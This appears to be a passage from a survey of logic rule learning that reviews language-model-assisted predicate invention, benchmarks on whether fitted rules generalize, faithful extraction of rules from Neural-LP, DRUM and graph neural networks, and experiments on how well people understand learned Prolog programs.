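ALBI combines predicates it already has and leaves predicate invention to future work. ADVENT uses a language model to invent predicates, then passes them to Aleph, an established rule learner that cannot invent its own.

The model receives five positive and two negative examples and proposes one or more predicates, each with a name and a definition. Prolog runs each definition on a sample of examples and lists the results for positives and negatives separately, which shows whether the predicate distinguishes them. The model has up to three rounds to improve its proposals. In one run on the concept "one pair", the model first proposed a predicate for two cards sharing a suit, but Prolog showed that it also held for negative examples. The model then retrieved the suit and rank of every card,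 which made the repeated ranks in the positive hands easy to see.

The test covered nine types of poker hand, from one pair to royal flush. Each hand became a train and each card a car, with the suit as its shape and the rank as its load. Translated back into poker terms, one invented definition and the rule that Aleph learned from it were:

```
has_duplicate_rank(Hand) ← exist_card(Hand,C1), exist_card(Hand,C2),
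                           C1 ≠ C2, rank(C1,R), rank(C2,R)
one_pair(Hand) ← has_duplicate_rank(Hand)
```

The definition is that the hand contains two different cards of the same rank. Seven language models each attempted all nine concepts five times. A run counted as a success only if it produced the rule the researchers considered correct.

| Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Aleph alone | 0% |
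| Invention without checks | 58% |
| Invention, with the language model criticizing its own proposals | 73% |
| Invention with Prolog checks | 80% |
| Invention with Prolog checks, but without earlier inventions | 67% |

Aleph scored zero partly because it had no way to state that C1 and C2 are different cards. Without that, it cannot define a pair, because any card has the same rank as itself. With the cards in five fixed positions, which made them distinct, Aleph learned six of the nine concepts. Its definition of "one pair" then needed ten rules, one for each pair of positions.

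Checking the inventions clearly helped. The advantage of Prolog over self-criticism is less certain, since the confidence intervals overlap (76 to 84 per cent for Prolog and 68 to 78 per cent for self-criticism). But self-criticism sometimes did harm, lowering QwQ-32B's success rate from 62 to 49 per cent because the model had no reliable way to tell which of its proposals were wrong. Prolog checks helped six of the seven models, and raised the success rate of the weakest, MiMo-V2-Omni, from 31 to 93 per cent.

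Reusing previously invented predicates helped most with concepts that build on one another. Success on the straight flush, which is both a straight and a flush, rose from 63 to 94 per cent when the model could reuse the predicates for a straight and a flush. Success on the flush, which needs only one shared property, fell from 100 to 91 per cent. The developers suggest that irrelevant predicates distracted the model, a problem that also affects symbolic learners when they keep every solution.

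The straight shows how the two parts of the system can complement each other. The language model invented has_consecutive_ranks, which requires five different ranks with a difference of four between the lowest and the highest. The predicate misses the hand 10, jack, queen, king, ace because the data count the ace as 1. Aleph learned a separate rule for that hand from the examples.

### Rules from pictures

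A multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, can also supply the facts. But it may report objects or colours that aren't there, and these errors enter the background knowledge. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a model often gets the form of a rule right even when it gets the content wrong. Its system, ILP-CoT, uses this to spare Metagol users from writing metarules by hand, as they normally have to.

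The model first describes the images as logical facts and proposes plausible rules. ILP-CoT then keeps the structure of these rules but discards their predicates. For instance, if the model proposes "dogs are blue", Metagol receives the template "? are ?" and may find that the correct rule is "cats are yellow". When Metagol finds no rule that fits, ILP-CoT queries the model again about each fact separately, corrects any that the new answers contradict, and restarts the search.

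Peng and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen-7B, on CLEVR-Hans, whose training images have misleading colours. ILP-CoT classified 82 per cent of the test images correctly. When the language model wrote the final rule itself, accuracy was 36 per cent, below the 52 per cent the model reached by classifying images without a rule. NEUMANN, the successor to αILP, reached 97 per cent with a perception network trained on similar scenes and 68 per cent without that training.

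In another test, people labelled images as liked or disliked, and the system had to state the rule behind their preferences. Human judges rated the table's rules as follows, with GPT-4o as the language model:

| Method | Fully correct with 5 liked images | Fully correct with 5 liked and 5 disliked images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone, asked directly | 38% | 14% |
| GPT-4o with the same steps but no logic learner | 42% | 34% |
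| ILP-CoT | not reported | 63% |

Negative examples made both versions without a logic learner perform worse, although such examples should make the rule easier to identify. Peng and colleagues think the model added exceptions in response to them, while Metagol rejected any rule that covered them.

The logic learner helped much less on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about transforming grids of numbers. With three older language models, it raised accuracy by only 0.25 to 1.25 percentage points over the same steps without it. Peng and colleagues name two main limits: perception errors increase with the number of objects in an image, and the method fails if the model can't propose a rule with the right structure.

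### Rules that fit the examples but miss the concept

A logic engine can reject a rule only on the examples it has, so a wrong rule that fits them all will pass. *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) uses problems generated from hidden formulas to measure how often a fitting rule is also the right one. Each problem contains several small worlds of up to 12 objects, with two properties, P and Q, and two relations, R and S. Labels show which objects belong to an unknown concept, such as "everything that x is related to by R has property P". The solver must write one formula that correctly classifies every object in every world.

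In *Hypothesis Frontier*, Batzoglou (2026) had a program try small repairs to the formula after each of a language model's attempts at these problems. The next prompt included the best formula so far and the objects it misclassified. In nine comparisons with the same model and the same maximum number of rounds, this method solved 6 to 25 percentage points more problems than repeating the original prompt.

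However, many solutions did not generalize. On 64 hard problems, six models found a formula that fitted all the training worlds 59 per cent of the time on average, but one that also held in new worlds only 23 per cent of the time. For the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 89 and 33 per cent. Its successful formulas contained an average of 197 symbols even after automatic simplification. A formula of this size often handles the training worlds case by case, much like a program that lists its positive examples as facts.

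A large size was a useful warning that a formula might fail in new worlds. Every formula no larger than the hidden one also held in the new worlds, but at most 1.7 per cent of those more than 25 symbols larger did. Simplifying the formulas afterwards helped little. On the hard problems, it cut their average size from 128 symbols to 98 but raised the share that held in new worlds only from 18.9 to 20.0 per cent.

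A symbolic search designed for these problems was better at finding the intended concept. On a broader set of 300 problems, its formulas fitted the training worlds in 60 per cent of cases and held in new worlds in 54 per cent. With the checking loop, the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro produced formulas that fitted the training worlds in 67 per cent of cases but held in new worlds in only 36 per cent. The symbolic search was helped by formula patterns written for this benchmark, which steered it towards compact answers. ALBI's perfect scores are hard to compare with either result because they do not include a test on new data.

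Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, looked more closely at the rules that language models prefer. They gave seven models facts about invented categories and observations to explain. The models often explained all the observations without finding the simplest explanation, and the gap remained for stronger models such as GPT-5.4. Common mistakes included:

- **Reversing a rule**, such as "all mammals are cats" instead of "all cats are mammals".
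- **Repeating the observations** as if they were an explanation.
- **Adding unnecessary rules**, such as separate ones for rats and squirrels when a single rule about rodents would do.
- **Using names that do not appear in the problem**, often copied from worked examples in the prompt.

A logic engine would catch some of these. It would reject "all mammals are cats" if the examples included a dog labelled as not a cat. But it would accept repeated observations and unnecessary rules, because both give the right answers on the examples. To rule them out, a system needs either more data or a preference for short programs.

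Choosing informative examples is another difficulty. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) describes a game in which a model sees three items, such as a bat, a bird and a small primate, and has to identify their category. The model can test other sets of three before it answers. If the category is "animal" but the model suspects "vertebrate", every set of vertebrates will fit, so the model can discover its mistake only by testing something outside the suspected category, such as three insects.

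GPT-5.2-Chat, the best of 12 models, won 75 per cent of its games and expected 27 per cent of its tests to confirm its guess. Most models without extended reasoning expected between 66 and 82 per cent of their tests to do so, and the best of them won only 41 per cent of its games. In many failed games, models also turned to superficial patterns, such as the first letter of each word. ALBI and ADVENT avoid part of this problem because Prolog finds counterexamples for the model, though only among the examples already provided.

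### Readable programs from an unreadable source

Nobody can follow how a language model arrives at a rule as they can follow FOIL's calculation of gain. This matters less if Prolog runs the finished program without the language model. The two rules for connected have the same consequences whether FOIL, gradient descent or a language model wrote them. A reader can trace a conclusion, prove the rules correct or edit them without knowing where they came from.

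ALBI gives the reader less information about the search than Popper does. Popper's first solution is guaranteed to be as small as the language bias allows, and if its search runs out of candidates, that proves no allowed program works. If ALBI stops after 20 iterations without an answer, there may still be a simple solution that the language model never proposed.

ILP-CoT loses more on CLEVR-Hans, because the language model also applies the learned rules to new images. Peng and colleagues found that the model did not always follow them. In such cases, a person could read a correct rule and still be misled about why the system classified an image as it did.

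Misleading predicate names are a separate risk. The tests that catch wrong definitions can't detect them, because Prolog gives the same answers whatever a predicate is called. Readers have to look at the definition to understand a label such as inv1, but they may not check it when the name is plausible.

In the poker rules, for example, the target name one_pair is misleading. Its rule accepts any hand with a repeated rank, including two pairs, three of a kind and a full house. ADVENT's test did not expose this, because the negative examples for each concept came only from lower-ranking hands, and hands below one pair have no repeated ranks. The invented name has_duplicate_rank is accurate. People chose the target name, and "at least one pair" would be a better one.

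*Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* tests how well language models name predicates that already have definitions. One of its programs came from Popper, which had learned when one place is reachable from another by road:

```
inv1(X,Y) ← road(X,Y)
inv1(X,Y) ← one_way(X,Y)
reachable(X,Y) ← inv1(X,Y)
reachable(X,Y) ← reachable(Z,Y), inv1(X,Z)
```

GPT-5 suggested the name direct_connection for inv1, which is accurate. Two other models suggested is_connected, which the researchers also accepted. But a reader could easily take "connected" to mean a route of any length, which is what reachable means in this program.

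Other names were plainly wrong. Only one of seven models correctly named the predicate meaning "is a divisor of", and most of the others used some form of "divisible", which reverses the relation. Four language models used as judges also picked the wrong name, while human judges picked the right one. However, 8 of 14 people wrongly gave full or partial credit to "ancestor" as a name for "parent".

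The models did best on familiar subjects such as family relations. The researchers judged the method unsuccessful on a real set of 24 predicates about molecular structure, where they could not tell without an expert whether many of the suggestions were meaningful. In early trials, some models also changed the rules they were supposed to name, which is worse than a bad name because it can change the program's conclusions. Having the model return only a name, which ordinary software then inserts, prevents this.

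A reader can check whether a predicate's name matches its definition by running the predicate on a case where the two might differ. A full house is enough to test one_pair. Running is_connected on two towns joined only through a third would show that it covers only a single step.

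## Whether the extracted rules match the trained network

Learning rules by gradient descent produces a network with soft weights and a program extracted from it, and the two can behave differently. Researchers usually test the network's predictions, but people read the program. When Prolog runs a program that a language model wrote, this mismatch doesn't arise because the program itself produces the answers.

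Suppose a learner in the style of ∂ILP gives a weight of 0.85 to the usual definition of connected and 0.15 to a faulty one, connected(X,Y) ← edge(Y,X), which follows arrows backwards. A threshold of 0.1 keeps both, so the printed program applies the faulty rule at full strength. If the only fact is edge(a,b), the program concludes connected(b,a). In the network, only the faulty definition supports that atom, so its value after one round of forward chaining is 0.15. Each later round adds the same weak belief again through the probabilistic sum, which gives 1 − 0.85^n after n rounds:

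| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of connected(b,a) in the network | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

If values above 0.5 count as true, a network that runs for one to four rounds rejects connected(b,a), but the extracted program accepts it. With five rounds, they agree. Raising the extraction threshold to 0.2 removes the faulty rule, but then the five-round network accepts an atom that the program can't derive.

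*Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) defines both kinds of mismatch. Extracted rules are *sound* for a network if, on every possible set of facts, the network predicts everything the rules derive. They are *complete* if, on every possible set of facts, the rules derive everything the network predicts. Rules with both properties are *faithful*. Completeness here concerns the network's predictions, whereas in the ILP learning problem it concerned the positive examples. Faithful rules can still be wrong about the world, because they reproduce the network's errors.

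*Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between unsoundness and incompleteness with a network that predicts flu for Alice, who has a fever and has been in contact with a flu patient. An unsound rule might imply that she has every disease a fever can indicate, including tuberculosis, which the network did not predict. An incomplete program might have no rule that leads to flu, which would leave her doctor without an explanation for the prediction.

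### Neural-LP and the problem of counting

Neural-LP learns chain rules for knowledge graphs, which are large collections of facts about how pairs of objects are related. It stores each relation as a matrix with a row and a column for every object and a 1 wherever a fact holds. Multiplying the edge matrix by itself gives the number of two-arrow paths between each pair of points. Neural-LP doesn't choose one relation for each step of a chain. For a chain of two steps, it multiplies two weighted mixtures of all the matrices:

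(a₁M₁ + a₂M₂ + …) × (b₁M₁ + b₂M₂ + …)

Further weights let it combine chains of different lengths. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each possible chain rule, so the score of a predicted fact is

the sum, over all chain rules, of (the rule's confidence × the number of ways its body matches the facts),

where a rule's confidence is the product of its weights. Neural-LP predicts the fact if the score exceeds a prediction threshold. To print a program, it keeps every rule whose confidence exceeds an extraction threshold.

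Tena Cucala and colleagues proved that the extracted program is sound if the extraction threshold is at least as high as the prediction threshold. A single match of any extracted rule then triggers the prediction, because the other terms can't be negative. With a lower extraction threshold, the program can be unsound.

Completeness fails because the network adds a rule's confidence once for each way the rule's body is satisfied. Suppose the rule linked(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), edge(Z,Y) has a confidence of 0.5 and the prediction threshold is 0.75. With one route from a to d, through b, the score is 0.5 and the network predicts nothing. A second route, through c, raises the score to 1 and the network predicts linked(a,d). An extraction threshold of 0.75 drops the rule and leaves this prediction unexplained. A threshold of 0.4 keeps the rule, which then derives linked(a,d) even when there is only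 one route and the network doesn't predict it.

No other set of ordinary rules would match the network either. Renaming c to b turns the four facts about two routes into the two facts about one route. An ordinary rule checks only whether matching facts exist, so any derivation of linked(a,d) still works after the renaming. A program that derives linked(a,d) from two routes therefore also derives it from one, where the network does not predict it.

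Tena Cucala and colleagues trained Neural-LP on 12 benchmark datasets and set the two thresholds equal, which gives the largest program guaranteed to be sound. The rules often derived less than 3 per cent of the facts that the network predicted on general-knowledge datasets, and typically 5 to 30 per cent on datasets about relations between word meanings. When the threshold was 0.5, they derived nothing. A rule's confidence in these models is the product of seven weights, most of them below 0.5, and 0.5^7 is about 0.008. Most predictions therefore came from many weak matches added together, and no single rule accounts for them.

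Their remedy, max-Neural-LP, replaces every sum with a maximum, so the two routes in the example, which score 0.5 each, still give 0.5 together. This makes the extracted program provably faithful when the thresholds are equal. They describe the accuracy of the two versions as comparable. Switching to the maximum raised accuracy on nine datasets and lowered it on three, in the worst case from 46 to 17 per cent. That drop was on one of the four word-meaning datasets, and both versions did worse than random guessing on all four.

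### What exact extraction costs

DRUM extends Neural-LP by adding up several sub-models, each with its own weights. *DRUM* (2019) explains that a single set of weights can give wrong rules a high confidence, because the second most confident rule must share a body atom with the first. For example, Neural-LP ranked son(B,A) ← brother(B,A) highly because brother also appeared in its best rule for son. Annotators who did not know which system had produced which rules read down each list until they found an error. They judged DRUM's rules more accurate and better sorted than Neural-LP's.

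However, the annotators judged whether the rules looked right, not whether they explained the network's predictions. Wang and colleagues found that the rules extracted from DRUM derived less than 7 per cent of the facts it predicted. They also proved that some DRUM models, like some Neural-LP models, have no faithful program of ordinary rules.

Rules that can require two objects to be different do better, because they can count. If a DRUM model links two points only when at least two routes of two arrows join them, this rule captures it exactly:

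```
linked(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), edge(Z,Y),
              edge(X,W), edge(W,Y), Z ≠ W
```

The rules only need to count a chain's matches up to a fixed number. If a chain has a weight of 0.3 and the prediction threshold is 0.75, three matches are enough to reach the threshold whatever the other chains contribute, so no rule needs to count to four. Wang and colleagues use this limit to extract a faithful program from any DRUM model.

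Several chains can contribute to one prediction, so the method has to check every combination of chain counts. One of the word-meaning datasets has only nine relations, but with their inverses these form 342 chains of one or two steps. Even if each chain were recorded only as present or absent, there would be 2^342 combinations for each target relation, a number with 103 digits.

Wang and colleagues offer two options that need less computation. One is to explain only the predictions on a particular dataset. For each prediction, their algorithm collects the paths that support it and turns them into a rule. The resulting program is sound on all data but guaranteed to be complete only on that dataset, so it has to be extracted again when the data change. The other option is to restrict the model. The last column below gives the average of the accuracies they report for 13 datasets.

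| Version | How it combines evidence | Faithful extraction | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRUM | Adds all matches and all sub-models | Possible, but rarely practical | 70% |
| SMDRUM | Takes the best match, adds the sub-models | Takes exponential time | 66% |
| MMDRUM | Takes the best match from the best sub-model | Took under three minutes | 62% |

The restriction's effect on accuracy varies widely. On family relations, MMDRUM was more accurate than DRUM (93 against 90 per cent), but on one general-knowledge dataset it scored 60 per cent against DRUM's 87. MMDRUM can learn only single chains, so it can't express the rule that people are citizens of a country if they were born there and live there, which needs two separate facts about the same person and country.

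Wang and colleagues warn that their faithful rules may be hard to interpret because the rules have many atoms in their bodies. They leave a similar analysis of ∂ILP to future work.

### Graph neural networks

Graph neural networks are a popular alternative for predicting missing facts. They represent each object by a list of numbers, and each layer updates an object's list using its neighbours' lists. Unlike the learners above, they have no weights that stand for particular rules, so researchers have to propose rules and prove that the network's predictions conform to them.

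*Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) trained R-GCNs, one of the best-known designs, on standard benchmarks and on data generated from known rules. Many of the networks reached high or near-perfect accuracy, yet the researchers verified that no ordinary rule was sound for them. Once an ordinary rule's body holds, adding facts cannot stop the rule from applying. But the networks have negative weights, so adding facts can cancel a prediction. Setting small weights to zero during training produced some sound rules. Removing more weights produced more sound rules but made the network less accurate.

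Banning all negative weights makes soundness easy to check in networks that combine neighbours by taking a sum or a maximum. To test the rule linked(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y), red(X), a researcher builds the two smallest sets of facts that satisfy its body, one where X and Y are different points and one where they are the same. If the network predicts the head in both cases, the rule is sound on all data, because extra facts can never lower the scores.

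In *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025) extended this approach to networks that use a separate scoring function to decide whether two objects are related. The function's score must never fall when its inputs rise, which rules out popular distance-based functions. They proved that a finite faithful program always exists for networks that take the maximum over neighbours. For networks that take sums, they needed to restrict the scoring functions further to prove this. In principle, the program can be found by testing every rule up to a certain size, but there are many candidates to test.

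The proof also reveals what such networks can't learn. If a network that takes the maximum obeys the rule that two arrows in a row link X to Y, it must also obey a broader rule, such as this one:

```
linked(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), edge(W,Y)
```

This is the faulty candidate from the connected task, which requires only an arrow out of X and an arrow into Y. The network computes one list of numbers for X and another for Y, and cannot check whether the two arrows meet.

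Networks that average over neighbours are harder to explain. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) shows that such a network can learn to predict a property whenever at least half of an object's neighbours have it, a rule that first-order logic can't express. Averaging also limits which simple rules can be sound. If "X is a professor if X advises a graduate student" holds for the network, then "X is a professor if X advises someone" must hold too, because thousands of other advisees could dilute the effect of a single graduate student.

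Morris and Horrocks measured what the ban on negative weights costs in accuracy:

| Dataset | Any weights | No negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| FB237v1 (general knowledge) | 68.7% | 71.8% |
| WN18RRv1 (word meanings) | 93.7% | 95.5% |
| NELLv1 (general knowledge) | 75.2% | 93.4% |
| LUBM (universities) | 97.1% | 91.5% |
| Data generated partly by rules with negation | 86.2% | 71.6% |

The ban helped on the three standard benchmarks, perhaps because it prevents overfitting. It hurt most where the right answer depends on a fact being absent.

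The sound rules revealed faults that were not visible in these scores. Some networks trained on LUBM had learned a rule with no conditions, which classifies everything as a publication. Morris and Horrocks attribute this to publications having no incoming links in this dataset. On FB237v1, they found an average of 29 such rules per network. On WN18RRv1, where accuracy was highest among the standard benchmarks, they found no sound rules of the simple kind.

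They can still explain any single prediction with a sound rule that describes the object's whole neighbourhood. On LUBM these rules averaged 25 conditions. Searching for a simpler sound rule before using the full one reduced the average to 11. The search found a simpler rule for all but 22 of the 1,990 correct predictions.

### Making the weights discrete or discarding the network

A different approach keeps the architecture flexible and pushes the weights towards values that correspond to definite rules. Differentiable Logic Machines do this with noise and a gradually sharper softmax, and Sharifi and colleagues add terms to ANDRE's loss that penalize ambiguous choices. The network and the program compute the same thing if every weight reaches 0 or 1, but rounding any weights that stop in between changes the predictions.

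*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) uses networks in which whole-number weights have an exact logical reading. A neuron that adds two inputs, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to 0 computes the Łukasiewicz "and". If it skips the subtraction and caps results at 1, it computes an "or". A weight of −1 can stand for "not". A neuron with weights of 0.8 and 0.9 matches none of these operations.

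Leandro compared three ways of getting whole-number weights on six datasets. Straight-through estimation, which rounds the weights to make predictions but applies the updates to unrounded copies, was the most reliable. It produced whole numbers in every run and had the best overall accuracy. The Levenberg–Marquardt method, which uses more information about the shape of the loss, converged in about six steps on one small problem, but it can settle on weights that are not close to whole numbers. Proximal regularization reached whole numbers consistently but failed on datasets with many active features.

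Even a neuron with whole-number weights may have no exact formula, because some combinations of weights match no single "and" or "or". In those cases, Leandro substitutes the closest formula and measures its similarity to the neuron as e^(−average error), so an average error of 0.05 gives a similarity of about 0.95. The formulas also have no variables, so they can describe the features of one object, such as its shape and colour, but can't define a relation between objects, such as "connected".

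Rounding trained weights to get rules tends to get harder as tasks grow. *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* (2023) tests networks with one layer of "and" units and one of "or" units. Thresholding the trained weights gave perfect rules on smaller problems, but not on those with more than 20 classes.

Users can also discard the network and run only the extracted program. Any mismatch then lowers accuracy instead of making the explanations misleading. Accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points for GLIDR on family relations, but by only 5 on average for NeurRL. Johnson and colleagues say that GLIDR's drop depends on how far the weights have converged, and that the soft predictions generally don't match those of any particular rule.

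Anyone who deploys the extracted rules has to test them directly, because published scores often describe the network. For example, the success rates Evans and Grefenstette report for ∂ILP measure its soft predictions, not the rules extracted from it.

Restricting the architecture is the only one of these remedies that guarantees, before training starts, that the rules will match the network. Any accuracy lost this way is lost by the network itself, so ordinary testing will reveal it. Pushing weights towards discrete values lets the network learn more kinds of pattern, but someone has to check after training whether it worked. Discarding the network suits tasks where the rules alone are accurate enough, but makes little sense when they reproduce only 3 per cent of its predictions.

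### Rules fitted to an ordinary network

Researchers can also fit rules to a trained dense network that was never designed to hold them. They usually measure the result by its *fidelity*, the share of test inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares answers with the correct labels. Repeating the network's mistakes therefore raises the rules' fidelity while lowering their accuracy.

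A fidelity score measures agreement only on the test inputs, whereas soundness and completeness cover all possible inputs. The faulty rule for connected would have high fidelity to a correct network on graphs where most points have many links, but low fidelity on long separate chains. Morris and Horrocks make a similar objection to other methods of explaining graph networks. One method fits decision trees to the network and reads rules from the trees, but the trees are not equivalent to the network, so the rules are not guaranteed to be sound.

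Fidelity can also look high when almost all answers are negative. Suppose a network predicts that 2,000 of a million pairs of objects are related, and the rules derive only 60 of those 2,000. The rules miss 97 per cent of the predicted relations, yet they agree with the network on 99.8 per cent of pairs. Tena Cucala and colleagues report the share of predicted facts that the rules derive, which is more informative in such cases.

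*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measures how closely a model's predictions obey rules supplied from outside. A good score doesn't show that the model uses those rules. In one test, a model's predictions followed the rules more closely than the dataset did, and the dataset violated some of the rules every time their conditions held.

Exact extraction from an ordinary network is possible in some cases. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a method that converts the whole network into a list of rules. The full list has 100 per cent fidelity, meaning that it always gives the same output as the network, so it is also equally accurate. On most of the datasets tested, it was more accurate than a decision tree or TREPAN, an older method that builds a tree from a network's outputs. A shorter list that keeps only some of the rules has a fidelity below 100 per cent, but still higher than that of either kind of tree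 on most datasets. The first few rules account for most of the agreement with the network.

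## Experiments on how well people understand learned rules

Even rules that match a network exactly don't help someone who can't follow them. Researchers often assume that people can understand a short logic program, but a few have tested this by giving people programs and seeing what they could do with them.

Muggleton and colleagues modelled their test on school reading exercises, in which pupils read a passage and answer questions about it. They define a program's comprehensibility for a group of people as the average accuracy with which members of the group can use it to classify new, randomly chosen cases, after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. The result depends on the readers as well as the program, so the two rules for connected might score highly with programmers and badly with schoolchildren.

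This definition makes Michie's ultra-strong criterion measurable, and King remarks that the criterion makes explanation an empirical question. The effect of a learned program is the accuracy of people who studied it minus the accuracy of people who studied only the training examples, and this difference can be negative.

### Four family relations

In the first experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, students read programs for grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. The researchers based these programs on textbook examples and called the target predicate p in all of them. To test whether an invented predicate makes a program easier to follow, they showed each student two of the four programs with a helper predicate, p1, which means "parent". The great-grandparent program takes 3 rules and 8 atoms with p1, compared with 8 rules and 32 atoms without it.

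Some students saw the familiar names father and mother, while others saw q1 and q2, with two-letter codes in place of people's names. For each program, the students answered seven questions. Five asked whether p was true of two particular people, and two asked who could fill a gap, as in p(john,X). Someone who guessed every answer would get about three right. The students also had to suggest a meaningful name for p, before or after answering.

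The participants were 87 cognitive science students who had all passed at least one Prolog course. Three didn't finish, and the researchers excluded six who answered "don't know" to more than half of the questions. Excluding these six probably raised the average scores, because they were among the students who understood least. The table gives the mean scores out of 7 for the remaining 78, with the number of students in brackets.

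| Relation | Named it correctly | Gave a wrong name | Gave no name | All students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) | 4.2 |

Students who found the right name scored higher on every relation. The gap was widest for the ancestor relation, where those who gave a wrong name did no better than guessing. But finding a name seems to be a sign of understanding rather than a cause of it, because students who had to think of a name first did not generally score higher than those who did so afterwards.

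Wrong names were often too narrow, such as "grandfather" for grandparent, or too broad, such as "related" for ancestor. More than half of the students misnamed grandfather, but they still averaged 5.15. People can therefore apply a rule fairly well without quite recognizing the concept it defines.

Length alone did not make a program hard. Great-grandparent is by far the longest of the four without the helper, but it had the highest average score. Ancestor is short but recursive, and fewer than half of the students named it correctly. However, the programs always came in the same order, so practice may have helped with great-grandparent, which came third, and tiredness may have lowered the scores for ancestor, which came last.

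The helper made no general difference. It came closest to helping on great-grandparent, where it cuts the program to a quarter of its length. Even there, the researchers report a benefit only for students who saw meaningless names and answered the questions before suggesting a name. These students scored about 1.6 points higher with the helper, with a p-value of 0.09. If the helper had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 9 per cent of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5 per cent. Because "parent" is an easy concept to recognize, this test also gave invention a better chance of helping than a test with most other learned predicates would.

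Familiar names helped more consistently. Students who saw the names "father" and "mother" had higher average scores on all four relations, although the difference was statistically significant only for "grandfather". These students may have relied partly on what they already knew about families, which wouldn't work in an unfamiliar subject.

Participants' training also mattered. In a pilot test, 13 of 16 computer science students with a strong background in Prolog and logic answered every question correctly.

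The experiment departed from the definition of comprehensibility by showing students the program again alongside the questions. Their scores therefore reflect how well they could use a program in front of them rather than how well they remembered it. This setup is closer to how an engineer would inspect rules in practice.

### A made-up chemistry problem

The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion directly. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent task as chemistry so that students couldn't recognize it. The students saw a list of reactions of two kinds, q1 and q2, written like q1(ab,ac), meaning that reaction q1 turns substance ab into substance ac. They also saw five pairs of substances labelled "exothermic" and five labelled "not exothermic". Metagol learned four rules of the form exothermic(A,B) ← q1(A,C), q2(C,B), one for each way to fill the two places in the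 body with q1 or q2.

Together, the rules mean that a pair is exothermic if two reactions in a row lead from the first substance to the second. They contain no invented predicate, although one meaning "either reaction" would have reduced the number of rules to three.

The participants were 43 students with a good background in Prolog and logic. Twenty-two of them first tried to work out the rules from the examples. The five positive examples included all four combinations of reactions, which was enough information to find the full answer. Only 13 attempted it, and one succeeded.

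The other 21 then classified new pairs and scored 1.76 out of 7 on average. After they saw Metagol's rules, they scored 5.24 on a similar test. A separate group of 21, who saw the rules without looking for them first, scored 4.33, which is not significantly different from 5.24.

The fairest estimate of the benefit is the difference between 1.76 and 4.33, because the students who scored 5.24 had already practised on one version of the test. But guessing would give a score of about three, well above 1.76, so many students probably chose "don't know". Part of the improvement may be that students were more willing to answer. The two groups who saw the rules scored 1.3 and 2.2 points higher than guessing would give.

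In 2026 King still cites this experiment as the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. It meets Michie's criterion, but in an easy case, because the students could already read Prolog and the four rules were almost identical. No group received the same definition in another form, such as the phrase "two reactions in a row". The experiment therefore shows that a correct definition is more useful than ten examples, but not that logic is the best way to express the definition.

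### Explanations that do harm

Ai and four co-authors found that explanations of a learned program can also leave people worse off. They taught people a strategy for noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Three early trials with the ordinary game showed no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played it well. They therefore disguised it as the Island Game, in which two players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. Each territory has one or more resources, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning sets match the lines of noughts and crosses.

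A relative of Metagol called MIPlain learned the strategy. Its background knowledge included the idea of a pair, which means that a player holds two places in a line and the third is empty. In plain words, it learned three things:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that once your opponent has blocked it you can still win in two.

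The players never saw the rules themselves. The researchers turned the rules into short texts and annotated pictures, with some adjustments by hand. During training, all the players chose moves in nine positions and learned which moves were right. One group also saw explanations of why.

To predict when such explanations help, Ai and co-authors proposed a "cognitive window" with two limits. Under the first, they expect an explanation to do harm if the program is too large for its readers to learn. They set this limit at the largest number of rules that everyone in a group can take in, then use the same bound that applies to learners with metarules to convert it into a number of possible programs. With four metarules, two predicates and two atoms per body, four rules allow about a million programs and seven rules allow about 34 billion.

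The other limit is on mental work. They expect an explanation to help only if following it takes less work than solving the problem with only the most basic concepts. To estimate the work, they add up the symbols in every atom a person has to consider. A board counts as 10, one for each of its nine squares and one for the board itself. Looking for a possible move then adds 12, the atom that links the old board to the new one adds 21, and confirming the result adds 1, for a total of 34 per move. Counting pairs saves work when a win takes two or three moves, because the player doesn't have to go through the opponent's possible replies. It doesn't save work when one move is enough to win.

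The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online, half of whom received explanations. The researchers had selected them from a larger group because their scores before training were close to average.

| Moves needed to win | Within the size limit | Saves mental work | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | No | No significant difference |
| Two | Yes | Yes | Better play (p = 0.028) |
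| Three | No | Yes | Worse play (p = 0.005) |

The results fit the predictions, and the evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. Only the harmful effect would remain significant after a common correction for three comparisons, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017.

However, Ai and co-authors estimated the size limit from this same experiment, so it is not an independent test of that limit. They asked some participants to describe their strategies, and concluded from the answers that people recruited online could handle about two rules and university students about four. The student data can't settle the question either, because the main analysis included only nine students, and only two of them were given no explanations.

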